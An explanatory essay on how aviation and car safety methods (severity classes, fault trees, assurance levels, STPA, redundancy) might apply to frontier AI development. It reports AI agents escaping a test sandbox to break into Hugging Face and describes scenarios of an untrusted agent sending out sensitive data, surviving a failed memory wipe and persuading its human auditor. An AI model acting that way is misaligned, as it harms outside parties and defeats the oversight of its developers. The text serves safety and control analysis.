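# Safety Engineering Lessons from Aerospace and Car Manufacturing for Frontier AI Developers

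## What aircraft and car makers do about safety, and why AI developers are urged to copy it

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that aims to keep machines from hurting people. Aircraft and car makers are among its oldest practitioners. Over roughly seventy years they have developed routines in which analysts list what could go wrong with a design, designers add backups, testers check the result, and investigators study accidents. In 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry argued that frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, should treat safety in a similar way. They were responding to a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments, including a July break-in by OpenAI's systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

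### Hazards, risks and safeguards

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Ice on an aircraft's wings is a hazard even if the aircraft lands safely, as is a brake controller that has stopped responding in a car on an empty road. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A safeguard is any measure that prevents a hazard or limits its harm, such as de-icing equipment, a second hydraulic line, a seat belt or a rule against taking off with ice on the wings. AI safeguards can be inside the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or outside it, such as filtering its output or blocking its access to a network.

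System safety is the practice of managing hazards across a whole system, including its people and procedures, from the first design onwards. It differs from reliability, the tendency of a part to keep working, because parts that all work as intended can still interact in a way that kills someone.

System safety took shape in American aerospace in the 1950s. Until then, aircraft makers had relied heavily on what engineers nicknamed "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying an aircraft, finding out what broke, fixing it and flying again. This approach worked badly for ballistic missiles, which carried large loads of volatile propellant and had parts built by many contractors. Several early accidents came from interactions between the parts, which no single contractor was responsible for checking. The US Air Force began to require hazard analysis before the hardware was built, and in 1969 the Department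 of Defense made the approach a general standard, MIL-STD-882. Car makers adopted it much later, after software had taken over steering, braking and engine control. Their version is called "functional safety", and its main standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011. It covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, so it is narrower than system safety as a whole.

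Four roles appear in both industries. The manufacturer designs and builds the machine, and the operator, an airline or a driver, runs it. The regulator sets the rules and can keep a machine out of use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. The accident investigator, in the US the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), works out what happened and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* reports, for example, that the NTSB sent the FAA 25 recommendations after the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407. The best-known change that followed, a 1,500-hour flying requirement, was not among them. Congress put it in a 2010 law, and it took effect in 2013.

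A frontier developer usually fills the first two of these roles, because it builds the model and runs it on computers it owns or rents.

### The safety record

Airline travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million.

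Progress looks slower once private flying comes in. The NTSB's figures for all US civil aviation, which Daleo compiles, show 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 and 4.5 in 2024, a fall of about a third, while deaths went from 477 to 321. (The rate matters more than the count. There were fewer accidents in 2020 than in 2024, 1,141 against 1,201, but people flew so much less that the rate was higher, at 5.6.)

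Crashes are now so rare that a year or two of crash counts can hardly show whether flying is becoming more or less safe, which is one reason the industry pays so much attention to near misses. US passenger airlines had no major fatal accident between the Colgan crash in 2009 and January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The writer James Fallows argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the foundations of this safety record may be cracking. Daleo doubts that the data support him, and points to runway incursions, cases where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. These fell from 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023 to 26 so far in 2026. The number of the most serious incursions fell from 22 in 2023 to seven in 2024, but rose to 14 in 2025, and there were ten in the part of 2026 that Daleo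 covers.

Driving has also become safer, though the gain is smaller. According to NHTSA, the US road death rate fell a bit more than fourfold, from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.26 in 2023. Roughly 41,000 people still died on American roads in 2023.

Vehicle engineering accounts for something like half of the improvement in car safety between the late 1950s and 2012. A 2015 NHTSA evaluation estimated that safety technology in the vehicle had cut the fatality risk to occupants of the average vehicle on the road by 56% over that period, a factor of about 2.3. Deaths per mile fell by a factor of a little over four. The comparison is very rough, because the first figure covers only occupants and the second covers everyone who died on the road. Better roads, drink-driving enforcement and emergency medicine are plausible sources of much of the remaining improvement.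 The engineering gains also depended on drivers and passengers. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives that NHTSA credits to vehicle technology, and in many places it took a law to get people to wear them.

A similar split is harder to make for airlines, because crew training, air traffic control and the habit of investigating every serious accident improved over the same decades as the equipment. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and cockpit warnings of approaching terrain and traffic have prevented many crashes. But Daleo notes that investigators of the Potomac collision found the alerting systems on both aircraft too limited to give the crews effective warnings.

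### How a frontier model is made and released

A frontier model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text, code and often images, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks where a program can check for success, such as writing code that has to pass a test. The result is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written requirements. An engineer can usually trace a line of flight software back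 to the requirement that called for it, but nobody can do this for a weight.

The developer then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with weapons, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. In many tests the model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on its own, inside a closed-off computing environment called a sandbox. The developer's staff often use a new model for coding and research well before customers do, so it can do damage before its release. At release, the model usually stays on servers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can add filters, start with a small group or withdraw the model later. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model. Each company sets much of this process for itself.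 Amazon, for example, has a responsible AI pipeline that runs through pretraining, post-training and evaluation, according to the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to protocols meant to keep its models from exposing capabilities that could create severe risks.

### What the advocates of 2026 meant

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training frontier models. On 15 September, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he described AI safety as a matter for engineers, not lawyers. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) reports his argument that AI is complicated but is still hardware and software that people built, so people and existing laws can control it. He argued that a company that lacks confidence in a product should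 hold it back, that the market already gives it reason to do so, and that new rules would add nothing. Huang advised running as fast as possible, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, had earlier used the same stage to ask the industry to check its own record, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

Huang gave a more detailed version a week later to the journalist Ezra Klein. Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the Hugging Face break-in. One was containment, since the testers had not isolated their agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He backed outside safety auditors and wanted labs to put far more of their effort into checking. If labs could not contain their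 experiments at all, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He relies on existing civil and criminal liability to punish anyone who ships an unsafe product. Klein replied by citing a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition presses each company not to slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise, saying that nobody forces a lab to ship. Infobae counters his faith in the market with the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software disrupted thousands of flights in 2024.

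In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, Hong (2026) reports that Huang has also compared AI to the car, which grew safer as the technology advanced. Deaths per mile did fall for decades, but from 1966 American car makers worked under a federal safety law that Congress had passed despite resistance from much of the industry, so the record cannot show what engineering would have achieved without new laws. Huang also has a financial interest. Hong observes that fast AI development sells Nvidia's chips, and that demand for protection against rogue agents would sell more of them. In late September Nvidia released its own software for confining and monitoring agents.

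Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the same conference on the same day and drew a different lesson from aviation, about how it handles accidents. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," and reports that he named the FAA and the NTSB as models to copy. Zhao (赵), in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, adds that he credited safe air travel to a culture of reporting, accumulated experience and oversight by federal agencies. Companies could provide the first two themselves, but the third needs a government. Zhao also reports that Altman wanted companies to be ready to slow down or even stop if they could not proceed safely. Altman later clarified that he had not meant to equate the Hugging Face incident with a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing". According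 to Financial Express' *Trust us*, his point was that the industry might avoid large accidents by learning quickly from small ones.

David Robinson does not think that learning from accidents is enough. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In early October he left and published an essay in *The Atlantic* that criticised the company's culture. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A longer reprint, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, includes his alternative, "something much closer to perfection the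 first time". Trial and error is the same method as fly-fix-fly, and Robinson's objection resembles the one that missile engineers faced in the 1950s, that some first failures do too much harm. He argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be far more damaging than any single reactor meltdown, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports.

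He points to the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" at nuclear plants and busy airports, as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard against the same hazard, so that one mistake does not lead to disaster. People operate both plants and airports around the clock, and he seems to have in mind a lab's daily operations at least as much as how it designs a model. Engadget's headline says he wants regulation, while Tom's Hardware reads the essay as an attack on culture that leaves rules and regulations aside. On either reading, he wants AI companies to learn from people in older industries who already know how to work this way.

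The fourth voice was Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), a business that rents out computing power. On 23 November he published a blog post against relying on a "kill switch", a single control that would shut down a misbehaving AI system at once. He wrote that trust comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (quoted in Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety*). This approach places the safeguards outside the model, so that safety doesn't depend on trusting the model itself. Aircraft designers treat engines similarly, assuming that an engine can fail and designing the rest of the aircraft so that the failure is survivable.

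Garman has a point about the switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so they can't be shut down from a single place, and that companies are instead trying layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they use. But controls and a switch are only partly alternatives. Airliners have both a handle that shuts off a burning engine and features designed to prevent the fire. Garman was also arguing for something his company sells. He urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to Moore (2026) in *Get the foundation right*, and about a week later AWS presented a strategy for AI agents centred on governance, monitoring and security, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*.

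### Two claims to test

Two broader claims underlie the comparison. The first is that the older industries became safe through standards and discipline, not open debate. Huang comes close to saying this when he calls AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings irresponsible and treats safety as work for engineers to get on with. The claim is stronger where engineers wrote a rule in committee and prevented accidents by following it, and weaker where the rule came out of a lawsuit, a hearing, a press campaign or an engineer's refusal to sign.

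The second claim is that the safety practices of aircraft and car makers carry over to advanced AI. Some of these practices depend on measurable failure rates or requirements that can be written down. Others depend on safeguards that do not all fail together, or on an outsider with the power to refuse approval. A learned component and the company that trains it may well meet the conditions for some practices but not others.

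## Finding hazards and deciding how much safety each one needs

An aircraft has too many parts for engineers to guard equally against every failure, so they first work out how a failure would affect the people on board, then put most of their effort into the failures that would kill. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aircraft covers this work. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. For detailed methods, it refers manufacturers to two documents from the engineering standards body SAE International: ARP4761, on analysing safety, and ARP4754, on managing the development of an aircraft and its systems. SAE published new editions of both, ARP4761A and ARP4754B, in December 2023.

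### Ranking failures by what they would do

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list every function of the aircraft and its systems, then ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked incorrectly or started when it shouldn't. They do this early in the project, before considering particular valves or circuits.

One such function is reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine air forwards. If a reverser fails to open on the runway, the crew still has wheel brakes, so analysts may rank the failure as minor. If it opens in flight, the aircraft can become uncontrollable. Analysts therefore list the two failures separately and give each its own severity class. That class determines the risk target and the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function.

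| Severity class | What the failure does | Highest allowed frequency per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconveniences passengers at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | D |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins, and may injure people | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Overloads the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them, or kills or seriously injures a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
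| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |

The allowed frequency falls a hundredfold with each step from minor to catastrophic. The figures are averages over all the flights that aircraft of one type will make. Data on component failures are rarely precise, so for the two worst classes the FAA can accept a result up to three times the target. It doesn't ask for a calculation for minor failures.

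Choosing the class takes judgement, and a wrong choice affects every later step. Before 1991, US regulators accepted that a crew could keep control of an airliner if a thrust reverser opened in flight, and Boeing ran its supporting test on the 767 at low speed. In May 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Boeing then added another lock to the reversers. Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault also contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

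### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and made a rough estimate that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left a budget of one accident per ten million hours for all the systems together. Adding up every hazard and comparing the total with this budget proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

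10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure

All three inputs are rough, and the equal split is just for convenience. In a fleet that flies 100 million hours over its lifetime, a single failure at the limit would have about a one in ten chance of ever happening. That fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody expects during the life of the fleet. But 100 possible failures at the limit would together cause about ten accidents. Most failures in a real design are presumably much less likely than the limit allows, since otherwise the accident record would be worse.

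The FAA doesn't treat 10⁻⁹ as a goal for the accident rate. A calculated result below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rarely the part breaks. The original Concorde standard relied on this rule so heavily that it set no number for individual catastrophic failures. The FAA has kept the old values because aircraft built with them, and with designs that tolerate single failures, have proved acceptably safe. That record supports using the two together, but it can't show how much the number contributed. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation and reports that Europe's regulator plans to apply the target to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas.

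### Fault trees and hidden failures

To compare a design with its target, analysts often draw a fault tree. They put the unwanted event, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight, at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the top event "minimal cut sets".

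The FAA gives a worked example that doesn't name the parts, but it can be applied to a simplified thrust reverser. Suppose a control valve opens by mistake once in ten million hours, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight. The reverser still stays shut if its lock holds, but the lock can break without anyone noticing. If locks break at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check them every 1,000 hours, the probability that the lock is already broken can reach 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of up to 10⁻⁹ per flight that the reverser opens by mistake.

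The example has six more cut sets, and the probabilities of all seven add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the target. The design still doesn't comply, because the FAA also limits hidden faults. The chance that the lock has already broken may not exceed one in 1,000, so mechanics would have to check it every 250 hours. If an aircraft already has a hidden fault, the combined rate of further failures that would cause a disaster may not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one part in the example fails at twice that rate. These limits exist because the average risk can meet the target even while some aircraft fly for weeks one failure away from a crash.

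The limits entered US rules in August 2024, fourteen years after an advisory working group recommended changes. This slow committee work fits the claim that standards, not open debate, made flying safe. But the revision also implements a requirement for clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times, which Congress passed in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes.

### Assurance levels for design mistakes

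Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break, but software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur, so it has no ordinary failure rate. Engineers also can't always find the mistake by testing everything because, as the FAA accepts, it may be impossible to work out every state a complex system can reach.

Manufacturers instead have to show that they developed the function with a degree of care that matches the severity class. Levels A to E in the table above are these degrees of care. Under DO-178C, the companion standard for software, a developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The objectives include reviewing the requirements and tracing the code back to them, and at level A someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

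An assurance level doesn't specify a probability of failure. Engineers who have developed software to level A generally leave programming mistakes out of the fault tree's calculations because they assume the process has made them rare enough. That assumption is hard to check. Even so, assurance levels are probably the part of aviation's process that AI developers can learn the most from, because they deal with a component whose failures nobody can count in advance. They are hard to apply to a learned component because most of the objectives start from written requirements, which it doesn't have.

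### How car makers grade a hazard

Car makers face the same problem, but drivers have far less training than airline pilots. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, analysts rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how much of the time a car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and E4 means more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

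For example, a power steering motor might turn the wheels by itself at 110 km/h. The car may swerve into oncoming traffic or leave the road, so the severity is S3. Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time at about that speed, so the exposure is E4. The car can leave its lane before most drivers react, so the controllability is C3. In the standard's table, this combination corresponds to ASIL D, the industry's highest integrity level.

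If none of the three ratings is zero, the table can be reduced to adding their digits. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. At parking speed, the same steering fault might rate S1, E3 and C2, a total of 6, and would not need an ASIL. The manufacturer has to design for the worst case, so the steering system gets a D. Analysts rate the hazard as if the system had no safeguards of its own, because otherwise someone could use a planned safeguard to argue that the same safeguard wasn't needed.

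An ASIL, like an assurance level, sets how carefully a manufacturer must develop the software. It also sets a numerical target for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should cause the dangerous event less than once per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). This is ten times looser than aviation's target, and there are far more cars than airliners. The same target allows more failures in a larger fleet. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, which is roughly 100 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every car's steering failed at exactly the ASIL D limit, there would be about 1,000 of these failures a year. Real steering systems presumably do much better.

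### Hazards without a broken part

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of its legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors had correctly registered movement, and the software had followed its instructions.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for hazards of this kind. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when a controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, often because its model of the situation is wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the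 control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they write scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command anyway.

Suppose a frontier developer is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent has tools for running code and sending network requests, and its targets are simulated computers inside a sandbox. The losses to avoid include damage to other people's computers and theft of their data. One hazard is that the agent can reach a system outside the test. The corresponding constraint is that the agent must not be able to reach any such system.

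The control structure starts with managers, who set the schedule and decide who may stop a test. The test team sets up the sandbox and chooses the agent's tools. The sandbox software allows or blocks each network request. A monitoring program reads the logs and alerts an engineer on call, who can stop the run. Analysts then take each command in turn. For the engineer's command to stop the run, it could go wrong in these ways:

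| How the command can be unsafe | What this would mean in the test |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent reaches an outside system and the run continues |
| Someone gives it, but in an unsafe form | The engineer stops one agent while copies of it carry on |
| The timing or order is wrong | The engineer stops the run after data has already left |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The team restarts the run before finding out how the agent got out |

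The last step is to write scenarios that explain why the engineer might stop the run too late. The alert may arrive among hundreds of others. The engineer may think the traffic is part of the simulation, since a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. Or the engineer may recognise the danger but need approval from a manager who wants the results before a launch. Nothing has broken in any of these cases, but each suggests a requirement, such as an automatic stop when the agent contacts an address that isn't on the list of simulated targets, or a rule that the engineer on call can stop the run without anyone's permission.

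A fault tree could include the same scenarios, but only if an analyst happened to think of them. In STPA, the analyst asks the same questions about every command, including those that managers give, so a scenario is harder to overlook. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An analyst doing an STPA beforehand would have asked what happens when the sandbox fails, though this is easy to say afterwards.

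### What STPA found in a frontier AI system

Mylius found that the safety frameworks frontier developers had published by 2025 mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what such a method would add, he applied STPA to a design that Tomek Korbak and colleagues had published earlier that year. In this design, an agent that an AI company doesn't fully trust runs research experiments for it. The agent can read and change files in a code repository and browse the web, while other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

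The analysis produced several unsafe versions of each command, and Mylius developed scenarios for four of them. In one, staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security team has no authority to insist on it. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nobody finds out because the system doesn't confirm whether the memory was cleared. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor to approve something they would otherwise have rejected. The first scenario may be the most useful, because an evaluation of the model would never reveal it.

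The comparison with earlier work is weak, however. Korbak and colleagues had offered a sketch that made no claim to be complete, so a second look was likely to find more. Mylius didn't compare STPA with an equally long session of unstructured brainstorming, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. He also analysed only one threat in a design on paper, and only the stage when the agent is already in use. A real company would have more safeguards and probably a messier chain of command. The results are qualitative, so a developer can't use them to estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

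Mylius expects developers to object that STPA takes too long. His best counterevidence is from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied it to the reliability of a service. Google judged that catching the defects they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google was assessing its own project, and service reliability is a more familiar problem than a deceptive agent. But the work took little staff time by the standards of a frontier developer. Mylius recommends a trial of about the same size, in which one or two people analyse one threat with help from staff who know the real system, then compare their list with the company's existing one.

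### Capability thresholds as severity classes

Frontier developers already have something like aviation's severity classes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI says a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes.

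Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow a similar logic. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

These thresholds rank how bad the outcome could be, but most don't include its probability. In ISO 26262's terms, they cover severity and leave out exposure and controllability. A developer using them doesn't have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, or how often someone would stop them in time. Like the car standard, the thresholds sensibly describe the danger before safeguards. But they classify what a model can do, whereas aviation classifies what happens when something fails, so a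 capable model is above the threshold even if nobody can misuse it. The class therefore shows that safeguards are needed, but doesn't determine how good they have to be.

The scale also has few levels. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). This changed little in practice, because the old framework allowed models to be released at either level. Aviation, however, keeps its lower classes because, as the FAA warns, failures that are each minor or major can be catastrophic in combination, so analysts need a record of the small ones. In an AI system, a monitoring gap and an overly broad network permission might each look harmless alone but be dangerous together.

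OpenAI's Astra model shows how developers apply the thresholds. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI was cautious in acting on a possibility it couldn't exclude. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA wants extra margin in the analysis or the design when a manufacturer can't validate the data behind an important conclusion.

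But OpenAI also writes the thresholds and decides what follows from them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework on 18 August, between the two announcements about Astra. Taking fourteen years to turn a proposal into a rule, as in aviation, would be far too slow for AI models. But if a developer rewrites the rules while a model is approaching the top threshold, it can see which wording would suit that model.

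The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version required too little assurance about safeguards to be much of a commitment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Assurance levels are meant to fill this kind of gap by assigning each severity class a list of work that somebody can check. OpenAI has since introduced staged reviews to assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, but there is still no numerical threshold for "sufficient".

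InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common capability limits. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would therefore quantify capability but not risk, whereas aviation's severity classes describe what happens to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

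### Should AI have numerical risk targets?

One argument for stating acceptable risk as a number is that words such as "sufficient" are ambiguous. One reviewer may take "sufficient" to mean a one in 100 chance of disaster and another a one in a million chance, and both may sign the same document without noticing that they disagree. A number would make the disagreement visible. It would also let a government add up risks across companies. If five developers each accept a 1% chance of a disaster every year, and the risks are independent, the public faces a chance of nearly 5% a year. Engineers could also divide the total acceptable risk among safeguards, as the Concorde regulators did with their 10⁻⁷ figure.

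Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a moderate version of this case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They argued that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, because risk is what people care about, but that risk is much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Similarly, the 10⁻⁹ figure is the reason assurance level A is so demanding, and the daily work consists of meeting the level's objectives.

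The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Aircraft parts have decades of failure data, while a frontier model may be in use for less than a year, and its successor may behave differently. Much of the danger also comes from people trying to cause harm. A filter that blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests this month may block very few next month, once someone has published a way around it. A precise figure could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement, especially if the company that produces it wants to release the model.

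Aviation practice supports much of this objection. The US rule for propellers, which CustomsMobile reprints, sets a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for individual failures. It also states that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low probabilities, so engineers have to rely on judgement, experience and sound design. In several areas the FAA does not use probabilities. It considers it infeasible to estimate how often crews and mechanics make mistakes, so manufacturers have to show that people can recognise a fault and deal with it in time. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from probability analysis because evacuations vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Its list of outside events to consider includes bird strikes and lightning but not sabotage.

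Aviation offers a precedent for using numbers where a problem has usable data and setting design requirements for the rest, but not for putting a number on deliberate misuse or on the chance that a model will turn against its developer. Some AI safeguards do have usable data. Suppose a monitoring program silently stops recording once every 1,000 hours on average. Somebody would have to check it every hour to meet aviation's limit of one in 1,000 for hidden faults. A daily check would give 24 in 1,000. A developer could adopt this limit now without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

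A target for the whole system would also need a unit of exposure. Aviation counts flight hours, but an AI developer could count conversations, hours of agent work, models released or years in business, and the choice greatly changes what a target means. For a service with a billion conversations a day, one failure per billion conversations means one failure a day. If the developer is instead counted as a single machine that runs all year, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about one chance in 114,000 each year. The second target looks closer to what people want from a limit on catastrophes, but it's much harder to support with evidence, because testing before a release can cover only a tiny part of the time involved. Aviation's severity scale also gives little guidance on how strict the target should be, since its worst class begins at two deaths and OpenAI's definition of severe harm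 begins in the thousands.

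## Redundancy, and failures that share a cause

Under aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, designers must plan for the loss of any part. They can make a system fail-safe, so that a fault puts it into a state where it can't do harm, as when a faulty railway signal turns red. Or they can make it fail-operational, so that it keeps working, usually because another part takes over. (The FAA uses "fail-safe" more loosely, for any design that survives single failures.) The choice depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a factory robot can but an airliner in mid-air can't.

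### Backups in aircraft and cars

Even an airliner has some parts that can fail safe. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe how the Airbus A310 controls its slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Two programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land without it. A disagreement between two programs shows that something is wrong but not which program to trust, whereas adding a third program allows a majority vote.

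The system of computers that steers a modern airliner has to keep working after a component fails. The Airbus A320 has five computers for pitch and roll, of two types with different processors and different software, so one design mistake is unlikely to disable them all. Boeing's 777 has three, each containing three different makes of processor. But Boeing compiles the software for all of them from the same source code, so a mistake in that code could in principle affect every one. Spare equipment also doesn't help if the software doesn't use it, as on the 737 MAX, where an automatic control relied on only one of two available sensors.

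A car can usually pull over, but its brakes and steering have to work until it stops. Hydraulic brakes therefore have two circuits, and a leak in one typically leaves the car with about half its braking. Many electric steering motors have two sets of windings with separate electronics, so the driver keeps some assistance if one set fails.

ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer split a demanding requirement between two independent parts, a method called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original grade. Splitting can save money, and it lets a manufacturer pair complicated software with a simple monitor that engineers can check thoroughly.

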